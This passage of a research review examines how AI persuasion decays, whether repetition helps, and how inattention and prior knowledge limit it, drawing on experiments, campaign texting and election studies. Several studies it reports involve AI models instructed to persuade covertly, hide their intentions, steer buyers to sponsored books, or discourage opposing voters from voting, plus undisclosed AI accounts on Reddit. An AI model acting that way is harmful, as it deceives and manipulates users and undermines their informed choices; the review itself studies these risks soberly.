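The donations involved real money, so they are better evidence than stated intentions. But as Linch points out, the sums were fractions of a pound. By comparison, AppcoUK's donors had given an average of about £36 each. Participants were also giving from a bonus they had only just received. The experiment did not test a slowed-down AI, so it can't show whether throughput explains the result. In the earlier petition experiments, giving facts about the issue was among the least effective ways to get signatures. Facts about what a donation would achieve may work better because they address a different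 doubt, about whether acting would make any difference.

### The follow-up survey

In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the same positions again, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among those who returned, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 scale points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4.

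Because some of the effect lasted, it is less likely that participants had simply told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. AI kept 14% of its effect and humans kept 5%, but both estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect of AI's arguments lasts proportionally longer. It is slightly surprising that AI's share was not smaller, because opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster, and AI's rapid messages left little time for thought.

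The donation effects did not last. When participants in the fourth experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither those who had talked to AI nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group.

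## How long does persuasion last, and does repeating it help?

The effects of AI models and expert persuaders had mostly faded after ten months. Greater skill can't stop people forgetting, but a persuader that can cheaply contact them again might replace effects as fast as they fade. Whether this works depends on how quickly people forget and how much repeating a message adds.

### How researchers measure decay

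Researchers usually measure how persuasion decays by surveying an experiment's participants again weeks or months later. The later effect divided by the immediate one is the share that lasted.

Dropout can distort this figure. Suppose a message raises support for a bus lane from 50% to 54%, and nobody changes their mind afterwards. In the control group, 60% of both supporters and opponents answer the follow-up survey. In the treatment group, 60% of supporters answer but only 50% of opponents, because the message annoyed them. Among those who answer, support is now 58.5% in the treatment group and 50% in the control group, so the effect seems to have grown from 4 points to 8.5.

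Researchers therefore check that both groups return at similar rates, and they recalculate the immediate effect using only the people who came back. These checks help, but people may leave the two groups in equal numbers for different reasons.

Surveying the same people repeatedly can make persuasion seem to last longer than it does. A woman who told a survey last week that she supports a new bus lane may say so again to be consistent, even if she has forgotten the argument that convinced her. Researchers can avoid this by interviewing different people each time.

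Retained shares are also imprecise because they divide one small, noisy estimate by another. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) showed Americans articles or a video clip from Fox News or MSNBC about breaking up large technology companies. A control group saw material about food and shopping. Participants then chose which of nine companies the government should break up, and answered again about a week later.

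| Message | Immediate effect, companies | Effect a week later | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSNBC video | +0.49 | +0.23 | 47% |
| Fox News video | −0.31 | −0.11 | 37% |
| MSNBC articles | +0.17 | +0.24 | 141% |
| Fox News articles | −0.21 | about 0 | about 0% |

It is unlikely that MSNBC's articles really became more persuasive over time while Fox News's lost their whole effect. In the second week, only the two MSNBC effects were statistically distinguishable from zero. Just 38% of participants in the article experiment and 54% in the video experiment answered the second survey. The results are reasonable evidence that a short article or clip can still have some effect after a week, but they don't reliably show how much of the effect remains.

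### Television advertisements fade within days

Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, measured how persuasion decayed during a real campaign. In January 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry was running for re-election, and his campaign let the researchers randomly choose when its television ads would start in each of 18 media markets and how many would run. Interviewers phoned voters every day to ask whom they supported, without mentioning the ads.

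Advertising that reached the average household about ten times in a week raised Perry's vote share by 4.73 percentage points that week. A week later, the effect was −0.17 points. J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads* calculates that the heaviest schedule cost about $3 million a week, or less than $5 per voter moved. This would have been a bargain just before an election, but the primary was not until March. With only 18 markets, the estimates are rough, and weekly figures can't show how the effect faded from day to day.

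*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) estimated how much of an advertisement's effect fades each day, using interviews with about 12,000 people during the 2000 presidential campaign. Pollsters interviewed a new sample every day, so nobody could drop out or remember earlier answers. The researchers matched each interview to the advertisements that had run in that person's area. An advertisement shown on the day of the interview had 38 times as much effect as one shown at some point in the previous six weeks.

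The effect took about four days to shrink by half. In 2006 races for governor, the Senate and the House, advertisements had about five times as much effect on the day they ran, but that effect shrank by half in only one or two days.

This is weaker evidence than the Texas experiment, because the campaigns chose where to advertise. But the advertisements had no detectable effect on people who watched no television news, as one would expect if the advertisements themselves were changing opinions. The estimated half-life in the presidential race ranges from two to 11 days, depending on the assumed shape of the decay. The curves that fit best drop steeply and then flatten out.

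Short-lived effects can still win votes if they come late enough. Hill and colleagues compared advertising with county election results in 2000, and found that advertisements from the day before the election had about 28 times as much effect as earlier ones. They estimated that a presidential candidate who showed two advertisements a day for six weeks, against the opponent's one, would gain 2.9 points on election day. About half of that gain would come from the final week. In races for lower offices they found no lasting effect. They give the example of Meg Whitman, who ran for governor of California in 2010 and outspent her opponent by $140 million to $25 million, mostly in the summer. She led until mid-September and then lost.

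Hill and colleagues' explanation is that most viewers don't form a settled opinion when they see an advertisement. If a pollster calls, they judge the candidate by whatever comes to mind, and last night's advertisement comes to mind easily. A smaller number think about the message when they see it and adjust their overall opinion, and that new opinion can outlast their memory of the details.

### Why did deep canvassing last?

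Kalla and Broockman ran the best-known experiment in which a short conversation had a lasting effect. In their study, published in 2016, canvassers in Miami tried to reduce prejudice against transgender people. They first invited 68,378 registered voters to an online survey that seemed unrelated to the canvassing, and 1,825 responded. The researchers randomly assigned these voters to a conversation about transgender people or one about recycling. When the canvassers visited, 501 voters came to the door.

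The canvassers asked voters to explain their views and played a video with arguments from both sides. They then asked voters about a time when someone had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to connect that memory with what transgender people experience. The conversations lasted about ten minutes.

Voters who discussed transgender people rated them about ten points more warmly on a feeling thermometer, a survey scale of warmth towards a group. They remained more accepting in surveys three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months later. About 77% of the people who came to the door answered the last survey.

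The experiment also allowed a comparison with advertising. In the six-week survey, the treatment group was 0.36 points more supportive of a law against discrimination, on a scale from −3 to 3. The researchers then showed everybody an advertisement attacking such laws, and support fell in both groups. By three months, the advertisement's effect had gone, but the treatment group was still 0.30 points more supportive. These estimates are only just statistically significant, and the groups had not differed on the law in the first two surveys, which did not explain the word "transgender".

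The effect may have lasted because voters put effort into the conversation. They had to state their views, recall an experience and draw a conclusion from it, whereas a television viewer can ignore an advertisement. This explanation fits an earlier experiment that Hill and colleagues describe, in which strong arguments about urban growth lost most of their effect within three weeks, except among the people who most enjoyed thinking hard.

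But Kalla and Broockman did not test a version of the conversation that required less effort, so other explanations are possible. The subject may have mattered, since many voters had probably heard little about transgender people and would hear little more in the next three months. Working America's early canvassing in Ohio lost its effect by election day, after voters had heard much more about the candidates. The people who answer surveys and open their doors may also be unusually receptive.

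Conversations with AI require effort too, and their effects don't always last. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants talked to chatbots that sided with their own party or the other one. Nearly all the reductions in polarisation had disappeared by the second survey. But in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot's effect on moral judgements lasted at least two weeks.

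*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) also found effects after two weeks. One of its chatbots favoured moral rules and the other favoured judging actions by their results. The shift towards rules had partly faded, while the shift towards judging by results had not declined significantly. But each group had only about 60 people, too few to tell whether the two effects faded at different rates.

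### Wear-in and wear-out

A persuader who can't make one message last can repeat it. Repetition may help at first because people need several exposures to notice and understand a message. Marketing researchers call this stage wear-in. In the later stage, called wear-out, more exposures add nothing or start to annoy people. Wear-out is different from forgetting, which reduces a message's effect between exposures.

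Schmidt and Eisend pooled earlier experiments in *Advertising Repetition* (2015) and found that attitudes were most favourable after about ten exposures. Persuaders can therefore repeat an advertisement several times before it does harm, though the ninth or tenth exposure may add very little. Recall rose steadily until at least the eighth exposure, but a person can remember an advertisement without agreeing with it.

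Janiszewski, Noel and Sawyer (2003) reviewed 97 studies of how people learn verbal material and concluded that the effect of repeated advertising also depends on the time between exposures, so ten advertisements in one evening don't have the same effect as ten over two months.

Repetition looks less promising in experiments with messages about public issues. In *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, Skurka and Keating (2024) varied how often people saw advertisements against distracted driving over nearly two weeks. Compared with unrelated messages, the advertisements didn't change attitudes or make people more tired of the messages, but they did make people think more about the subject and feel more resistance to being told what to do. Anger increased steadily with each exposure. Most people probably opposed distracted driving already, so there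 may have been little room to persuade them.

Repetition can also have opposite effects on different people. Harvard Chan School's *Lessons learned* describes an experiment in which 845 people repeatedly saw climate messages. With repetition, those who viewed scientific authority favourably found the messages easier to understand and became more supportive of action. Those who viewed it unfavourably found the messages more tiring and became less supportive. A campaign that repeats its message to everyone could therefore reduce support among some of the people it most needs to persuade.

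In an earlier experiment on marijuana legalisation, Baum and colleagues tried to measure directly whether the effects of political messages accumulate. They showed some people a partisan article in each of two consecutive weeks and others an article only in the second week. Two articles did not have a reliably larger effect than one, but the estimates were extremely imprecise. The experiment had nine combinations of articles with at most 148 people in each, and the interval for the effect of two Fox News articles ran from about −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one.

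The researchers calculated that even if a second article added as much as the first, a reliable test would need 11,028 people for the simplest design and 33,083 for the full one. They expect the second article to add less, in which case the test would need even more people. One earlier experiment they review found that a second exposure added something, but less than the first, and another found that it added nothing.

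### The carry-over model

A simple model, common in research on advertising, shows how forgetting and wear-out combine:

stock(t) = new effect(t) + λ × stock(t−1)

The stock is the total effect in week t, and λ (lambda) is the share of last week's stock that remains. Suppose the first contact moves opinion by four percentage points and λ is 0.7. Without another contact, 2.8 points remain after a week and just under two points after two weeks.

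The result of weekly contact depends on what each new contact adds:

| Week | One contact only | Every contact adds 4 points | Each adds half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 10.1 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 |

If every contact adds four points, the stock grows until it reaches 4/(1 − 0.7), or 13.3 points, where forgetting removes four points a week. If each contact adds half as much as the last, the stock peaks at 4.8 points in the second week and then falls, even though the persuader still contacts everyone every week. By the tenth week, the persuader has made ten times as many contacts as in the first column and is only about a third of a point ahead.

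Estimates of λ from the evidence on decay vary widely. The table converts each result to a weekly rate, and the last column shows how much steady weekly contact could multiply the effect of one contact if there were no wear-out.

| Evidence | Share left | λ per week | Largest multiple, 1/(1 − λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas television advertisements | About none after a week | 0 | 1 |
| Presidential advertisements, 2000 | Half after four days | 0.3 | 1.4 |
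| GPT-4o conversations | 36–42% after a month | 0.8 | 5 |
| Claude conversation on tuition | 45% after five weeks | 0.85 | 6.7 |

The figure for GPT-4o comes from a follow-up in Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments. The effects of the AI conversations faded far more slowly than those of the television advertisements, but this doesn't show that AI produces longer-lasting effects. Chen and colleagues' three-minute video on tuition kept the same share of its effect as their chatbot. Both studies were forced-exposure experiments on policies that people would probably hear little about in the following weeks. The television advertisements concerned candidates in the middle of a campaign, and viewers could ignore them.

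A single λ also doesn't account for the slow decay that comes later. With λ at 0.8 a week, less than 0.01% of an effect would remain after ten months, but in the experiments with expert persuaders, 14% of AI's effect remained. Like the advertisements in the presidential race, these conversations seem to have had a large effect that faded quickly and a small one that lasted. A persuader could slowly build up the lasting effect through repeated contact, as long as later contacts still added to it.

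### Could a machine outrun forgetting?

Low cost lets a machine make many more contacts, but the long-run result depends on how much each contact adds for someone who has already had many. If that amount settles at a steady level, then:

long-run stock = amount each later contact adds ÷ (1 − λ)

With λ at 0.7, later contacts that each add one point would maintain an effect of 3.3 points. If they each add a tenth of a point, the effect settles at a third of a point, even if the contacts are free. In the example where each contact adds half as much as the last, even people who never forgot anything would move by no more than eight points in total (4 + 2 + 1 and so on).

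More frequent contact helps only a little in that example. With daily instead of weekly contact and the same rate of forgetting, the stock would peak at 6.7 points on the fourth day. If every daily contact added four points, the model would predict an effect of about 80 points, which is not credible because each success leaves fewer people to persuade. Some wear-out is therefore inevitable, and the benefit of more frequent contact depends on how severe it is.

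Wear-out may be less of a problem for an AI model than for an advertisement because the model doesn't have to repeat itself. It could remember what it said last week, ask whether the person still had doubts, and offer a new argument. But its best arguments would probably come first, and people who remained unconvinced after several conversations would be harder to persuade than those who changed their minds early.

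*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that opinion changes became rarer as long conversations went on. From the 21st turn onwards, people only occasionally changed their positions. This is consistent with diminishing returns, although a new conversation a week later might have more effect than a 22nd turn.

Recent studies of repeated AI conversations don't yet measure what later conversations add. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected four weekly conversations from each of 770 Italian adults, who discussed climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics with the same AI model every time. After each conversation, participants rated how far it had changed their opinion. But the study had no control group, and the models were instructed to point out fallacies rather than argue for a chosen position. The dataset also includes only people who completed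 all four sessions, out of 2,644 who registered. It therefore excludes anyone who got bored and left early, and a study of wear-out needs to measure boredom.

In a month-long study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), people's agreement with the AI during conversations rose from 20.9% at the start to 28.5% in the fourth week, with most of the rise in the first two weeks. People may have grown easier to persuade, or they may have got used to the task. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people repeatedly exposed to manipulative AI messages recovered less from the messages' influence, a possible sign, according to the study, that the effects accumulate.

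Repeated contact may make people more trusting, as in Akbulut and colleagues' five-day experiment, or more cautious, as in Liu and colleagues' quiz. Hölbling and colleagues call for longer studies of whether the effects of AI persuasion persist, strengthen or decay. Researchers could measure what later conversations add by randomly assigning people to one, two, five or ten conversations, all ending on the same date, and surveying everyone afterward, including those who dropped out.

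Even if repetition adds little, a machine could reduce the damage from forgetting by contacting everyone shortly before the vote. Suppose a team of canvassers needs ten weeks to visit every voter on its list once. Each visit moves opinion by four points, and 70% of the effect remains after each week (λ = 0.7). By election day, voters visited in the last week still have the full effect, but those visited in the first week have almost none, and the average is 1.3 points. A machine that had the same conversation once with every voter in the final week would move average opinion by four points, about three times as much.

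Concentrating on the last week would also be much cheaper than repetition. At Chen and colleagues' figure of $2.39 per conversation, one conversation in the last week would cost about $60 per person persuaded. Ten weekly conversations would cost about $184 per person persuaded if each added four points, and over $4,000 if each added half as much as the one before.

But the machine would have to find millions of people willing to talk in the same week, when every other campaign was trying to reach them. The calculation also assumes that a late conversation works as well as an early one, and Kalla and Broockman's results for general elections are a reason to doubt that.

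## How much persuasion fails because people are not listening?

Inattention probably explains much of why AI persuaders achieve more in experiments than elsewhere. In a recent experiment, an AI model that argued openly, in a conversation the researcher arranged, shifted answers on an economic policy by 21 percentage points. A chatbot that had to wait for the subject to come up shifted them by only one point.

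### From forced exposure to ordinary life

Chen and colleagues draw on the political scientist John Zaller's 1992 argument that people have to receive a message before they can accept or reject it. Experiments that force people to see a message guarantee that they receive it, so these experiments measure only whether people accept it.

Multiplying the effect in a forced-exposure experiment by the contact rate doesn't reliably correct for this, because the people who notice a message aren't a random sample. Suppose every voter in a town gets a leaflet about a new bus lane, and half of them follow local politics. In that half, 40% read the leaflet, but it raises those readers' support by only two points because they already know the arguments. Only 5% of the other voters read it, but it raises those readers' support by eight points.

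An experiment that made everyone read the leaflet would find an average effect of five points. Since 22.5% of voters actually read it, multiplying the effect by that share predicts a gain of 1.1 points across the town. The real gain is 0.6 points, because most of the people who would be easiest to persuade throw the leaflet away.

Experiments can also underestimate how much a message persuades people. Someone who looks up the bus lane because she hasn't made up her mind may be easier to persuade than the average participant.

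In ordinary life, long conversations probably lose more to inattention than leaflets do, because they ask more of people. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*, which covers large British experiments on AI conversations, reports that the researchers acknowledge this. AI is most persuasive when people engage at length with dense arguments, they note, but such engagement may also be the hardest thing to achieve in the real world.

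### Does reach matter more than persuasiveness?

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have focused on the wrong factor. They usually measure how much a message moves each person who sees it, but its total effect also depends on how many people see it.

Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content does, but highly persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. The essay concludes that an average message with a huge audience generally has more influence than a highly persuasive message with an average audience.

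A campaign advertisement's reach can also matter more than its persuasiveness. In Hewitt and colleagues' archive, the average presidential advertisement in 2020 had an effect of 0.85 scale points, and one that just made the top 2% would have had an effect of about 1.5 points. If the average advertisement reached 100 times as many people as the stronger one, its total effect would be about 55 times as large. Reach could also make up for AI's advantage over people. Even the random laypeople in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had more than a third of AI's effect, so a layperson with three times the audience would have a slightly larger total effect than AI.

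Persuaders who put out more content can also be less persuasive per message. In their experiment with video creators, Chmel and colleagues found signs of two routes to influence. Creators who won their viewers' trust without open partisanship were more persuasive per video. Others were trusted less but partly made up for it with a large amount of political content. Participants also kept watching their assigned creators after the experiment stopped paying them to, so a persuader who pays for attention once may keep some of it without paying again.

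Reach matters less when only a few people make the decision. If a committee of 13 councillors will vote on the bus lane, a good conversation with one undecided member may achieve more than a video with a million views. Reach also achieves little when the effect per person is close to zero. Allcott and colleagues, for example, detected no effect from removing political advertisements on Facebook. The number of times an advertisement is shown also overstates attention, because a person who scrolls past it counts the same as one who watches it to the end.

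A persuader also can't always change what varies most. A campaign can't simply decide that its video will be popular. If it buys its audience, doubling the reach about doubles the cost, but a message that is twice as persuasive costs no more to show. The essay's argument is therefore a better guide to which content influences a society than to what a particular campaign should improve.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

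A chatbot with regular users already has an audience. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested how much such a chatbot could influence people if its purpose were hidden. He published his plan in advance, then randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups for an eight-week field experiment.

One group used a chatbot built to argue against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. It did not reveal that it was trying to persuade them. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

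| Treatment | Shift in attitudes, standard deviations | Equivalent on a yes/no question, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

In the third group, one open conversation changed similar people's views on the same policy by a large amount. This makes it unlikely that the stealth effect was tiny because views on the policy were too firm to change, or because the survey could not detect a change.

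The stealth effect may be zero. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be roughly 0.04 to 0.09 standard deviations, depending on how well people's earlier answers predicted their later ones. The true effect could also be two or three times the estimate, but it would still be far smaller than the effect of the overt conversation.

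Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation. The result supports this conclusion for one policy, which users didn't have to mention.

### Was the topic rare or the argument weak?

The stealth chatbot could have failed because the policy seldom came up, or because what it said had little effect when the policy did come up. Only the first is a failure to get people's attention. The overall effect is the share of users who raised the topic multiplied by the average effect on those users, so each possible share implies a different effect:

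| Share of users who raised the topic | Implied effect on them, standard deviations | Compared with the overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.36 | About the same |
| 25% | 0.14 | 38% |
| 50% | 0.07 | 19% |
| 100% | 0.03 | 9% |

If only about one user in 11 raised the policy, that alone could explain the whole gap, but if every user raised it, the chatbot's arguments must have been very weak. For the first row, the yes/no question implies about one user in 21 instead of one in 11, though rounding makes that ratio less reliable.

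Forgetting may also explain some of the gap. The overt conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use, while a stealth argument could have come at any time during them. In an earlier British experiment, the effects of GPT-4o conversations faded by the equivalent of about a fifth each week. At that rate, arguments spread evenly over eight weeks would have kept about half their effect on average by the end. The rarity of the topic and forgetting could then together explain the gap if about 18% of users had raised the topic once.

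Hiding the intention to persuade probably did not weaken the arguments much. *Just the facts* tested a version of the AI that was not instructed to persuade and only gave relevant facts and counterarguments. This version reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 scale points. That was not detectably different from the standard version's effect, although the data are also consistent with an effect about a third smaller than the standard version's. Another version wrote about half as many words and reduced belief by 13.8 points.

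But even that shorter version wrote 588 words and made nearly 18 factual claims per conversation, all on a subject the participant had agreed to discuss. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a payslip might get two sentences about tax policy before the conversation returns to the payslip. If the number of relevant claims matters as much as Hackenburg and colleagues think, those two sentences would have only a small effect.

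Covert persuasion can work better when the subject is certain to come up. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose an e-book from a real catalogue and could keep it or exchange it for $1. When an AI model had instructions to steer them towards sponsored books, 61.2% chose one, substantially more than when the sponsored books only appeared in the results. Only 17.9% noticed any bias, and 9.5% did when the model also had instructions to hide its intentions. But every participant had come to choose a book, and few would have objected strongly to the sponsored ones.

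These results make it plausible that much of the stealth chatbot's failure came from people rarely encountering its arguments, but they can't show the exact proportion. Conversation records could help measure it. The stealth and ordinary chatbots behave the same way until a user first raises the policy, so the users who raise it should be similar in both groups. Comparing only those users would show how persuasive the hidden arguments were when people encountered them.

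### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns have to approach voters themselves, and in 2026 a growing number did so with AI-written text messages. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how campaigns give a model approved material and tell it how to talk to voters. The model can then hold thousands of conversations a day, record what people care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, used the technology even though he calls himself "personally pretty against AI".

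NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some people in the political texting industry expect AI to transform campaigns because it can answer voters' questions and collect their concerns. Others in the industry think political texts are limited and annoying, and that AI won't change that.

Tadepalli cites CBS News for one campaign's results. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. If a campaign texted a million voters and got the same response, the numbers would be:

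| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Voters texted | 1,000,000 |
| Replies | 17,000 |
| Long conversations | 1,700–3,400 |
| Changed answers that day, at 21 points each | about 360–710 |

The last row combines figures from two studies. The response rates come from one campaign, while the 21-point effect comes from Kalla's experiment, which arranged overt conversations about an economic policy. People who answer a campaign's text may already support the candidate, or may just want to complain. An hour of texting can also consist of a few short messages with long gaps. Some of the changed answers would revert within weeks.

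The calculation leaves out any effect on people who replied only briefly. But even if all 17,000 people who replied had moved by 21 points, the campaign would have changed about 3,600 answers, or 0.36 points across everyone it texted. A perfect persuader could have moved at most the 1.7% of the list who replied. Better arguments can't raise that limit, and the reply rate may fall as more campaigns send such texts.

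AI doesn't make many more people reply, but it lets a campaign talk to everyone who does. If a volunteer could handle 12 conversations an hour, answering 17,000 people would take more than 1,400 hours, which a small campaign could rarely manage.

### Do missing effects show that AI persuasion fails?

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli similarly describes the experiments as "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer for long conversations, treat the AI as a trustworthy source and let it write several paragraphs at a time.

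Tadepalli also argues that if AI were a powerful persuader outside experiments, its effects would be visible by now. Besides the midterms, he points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

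Those operations support the argument about attention better than the one about persuasion. If almost nobody read the posts, we can't tell from their failure whether they would have persuaded readers. The first report also came out in 2024, so it is poor evidence about newer operations.

Seeing no effect from persuasion is informative only if an effect would have been large enough to see. The texting calculation gives at most 710 changed answers per million voters. An opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, or 30,000 people in a million, so even a texting campaign 40 times as effective could go unnoticed. The lack of a visible effect is evidence against claims that AI is already shifting whole electorates by ten points or more, but a small effect would look the same as none.

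Successful covert accounts are also hard to notice. Tadepalli asks whether anyone has seen an anonymous account change someone's mind with an AI-written slogan, but people mostly recognise the clumsy accounts. University of Zurich researchers secretly tested AI on Reddit with 34 accounts, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), and posted more than 1,500 comments over four months. They told the moderators only after the experiment ended, and the public learned about it more than a month later. Persuasion by AI can therefore go on for months without outsiders recognising it.

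### When people ask the questions

The main reply to Simon and Tadepalli is that AI doesn't always have to win people's attention, because many people start the conversation themselves. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, makes this point, and its writer says they routinely ask AI about major news events. Chen and colleagues also expect the risk of AI persuasion to grow as more people use chatbots.

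Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports that campaigns are learning to influence what chatbots tell voters. Jordan Haines, chief technology officer of Run for Something, which encourages liberal-leaning people to run for office, said candidates have more control over these answers than they realise. A voter who asks a chatbot about two candidates for county treasurer has already raised the subject and may have no firm opinion to overcome.

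People, even experts, can defer heavily to AI when they ask it for help. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of four decisions about the analysis, the agent favoured one of two defensible options, chosen at random. The specialists followed the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, and only 15% mentioned it when they explained their choices. These were technical decisions with no clear right answer, so the result may not apply to political loyalties.

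Simon and Tadepalli are right about campaigns that have to approach voters. The low response to AI texts and the cost of recruiting people for chatbot conversations both fit their argument. Their argument is weaker when people ask a chatbot for advice. Kalla's experiment is the best evidence so far on such cases, and it suggests that even regular use of a chatbot has little influence on users' views of a particular policy. It doesn't show what would happen in the last week of an election, when many users might ask how to vote.

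A small effect could also matter if it reached enough people. If eight weeks of stealth persuasion moves opinion by one percentage point, a chatbot with a million users would change about 10,000 answers, at least 14 times as many as the texting campaign. A candidate who influences public information about the race has far less control over what a chatbot says than the company that operates it. Only the company, or someone who had taken over its system, could reproduce what Kalla tested.

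## Why do some opinions hardly move even when people listen?

People can listen to an argument and still barely change their minds. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), Americans talked to an AI that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The two groups ended up about three points apart on a scale from 0 to 100. For a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, the gap among people with moderate views was 23 points. Participants in both experiments had to hold the conversation, so inattention can't explain the difference.

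### How knowledge dilutes a message

People may average what they hear with what they already know. Suppose two women both rate a planned bus lane at 40 out of 100. One has just moved to the town and has heard two relevant facts about the lane. The other has followed the debate for years and has heard 38. Each then reads a leaflet containing two facts that are new to her and that, taken alone, would justify a rating of 80. If every fact counts equally, then:

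new rating = (old facts × old rating + new facts × rating they justify)/(old facts + new facts)

The newcomer's rating rises to (2 × 40 + 2 × 80)/4, or 60. The well-informed woman's rises to (38 × 40 + 2 × 80)/40, or 42. The leaflet moves the newcomer's rating ten times as far, although neither woman is being stubborn.

Party loyalty could produce the same result. If the newcomer distrusted the party behind the leaflet and gave its facts a twentieth of their normal weight, she would also move by only about two points. A small effect therefore doesn't show whether voters are well informed or biased.

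Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, separated the effects of party loyalty and prior knowledge by comparing candidates within one election. In 2020, voters knew more about Trump than about Biden. Across four survey experiments with 113,742 people and 291 messages, information about the candidates voters knew less about persuaded them more. Party loyalty alone wouldn't explain this difference, since voters had the same loyalties whichever candidate the message described. Trump and Biden differed in more than familiarity, but the result is good evidence that prior knowledge limits persuasion.

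### Three elections and a ballot measure

Lin and colleagues ran their American experiment in late August and early September 2024. Participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly Harris) to 100 (strongly Trump). The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss either the policy issue or the personal quality that mattered most to them, and randomly paired them with an AI that supported Harris or Trump. Participants explained their views in writing, and the AI used those answers in a three-round conversation that took about six minutes.

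The later experiments, held before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, covered only policy. The AI argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre in Canada, and for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki in Poland. The table shows how far apart the two groups in each experiment ended up.

| Contest | Participants | Gap, scale points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president, all conversations | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
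| US president, policy only | 1,163 | about 3.8 | – |
| Canada | 766 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Poland | 523 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |
| Massachusetts ballot measure, moderate views | 193 | 22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 |

Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*, puts the American shift at nearly four points, close to the figure for conversations about policy.

The election experiments had no neutral control group, so each gap combines movement towards one candidate with movement towards the other. In Canada and Poland, each AI moved people about five points towards the candidate it supported.

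The conversations also changed how people said they would vote. The share choosing a given candidate differed between the two groups by two to three percentage points in the United States, eight to ten in Canada and six to nine in Poland. Among Canadians and Poles who had not initially supported the AI's candidate, about 10% switched to that candidate. That figure probably includes some people who would have changed their answer anyway.

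The Massachusetts experiment did have control groups for people with strong views. Arguments for legalising psychedelics raised support among strong opponents by 14.8 points, and arguments against it lowered support among strong supporters by 5.6 points. With only about 50 opponents and 100 supporters in each group, the difference between those two effects could be due to chance.

### Does familiarity explain the American result?

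Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans moved less because they had already heard so much about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. Other findings fit this explanation. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that people who knew less about politics were the most persuadable. The study's peer-review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, adds that effects were smaller among people more involved in politics. But these comparisons were exploratory, and people who follow politics may also have stronger party loyalties.

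The experiments also differed in ways unrelated to the candidates. In the United States, the researchers told the AI both to win over the opposing candidate's supporters and to discourage them from voting. A Harris supporter might have heard that Trump was the better choice and that voting wasn't worth the trouble. Lin and colleagues removed this instruction in Canada because they thought the mixed message might have weakened the effect. Half of the American conversations focused on personality, which also lowered the average, but even in the policy conversations the gap was less than half as large as in Canada or Poland.

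The number of parties could matter too. Someone who dislikes both main candidates in a multi-party election can choose a third and may be less attached to that choice.

Differences between the participants don't seem to explain the result. People who trusted AI more tended to move more, but Canadians trusted it less than Americans did (an average of 42 out of 100, compared with 54) and still moved further. Average interest in politics was similar in all three countries. Americans also had room to move, since a Trump supporter who starts at 100 can move up to 100 points towards Harris.

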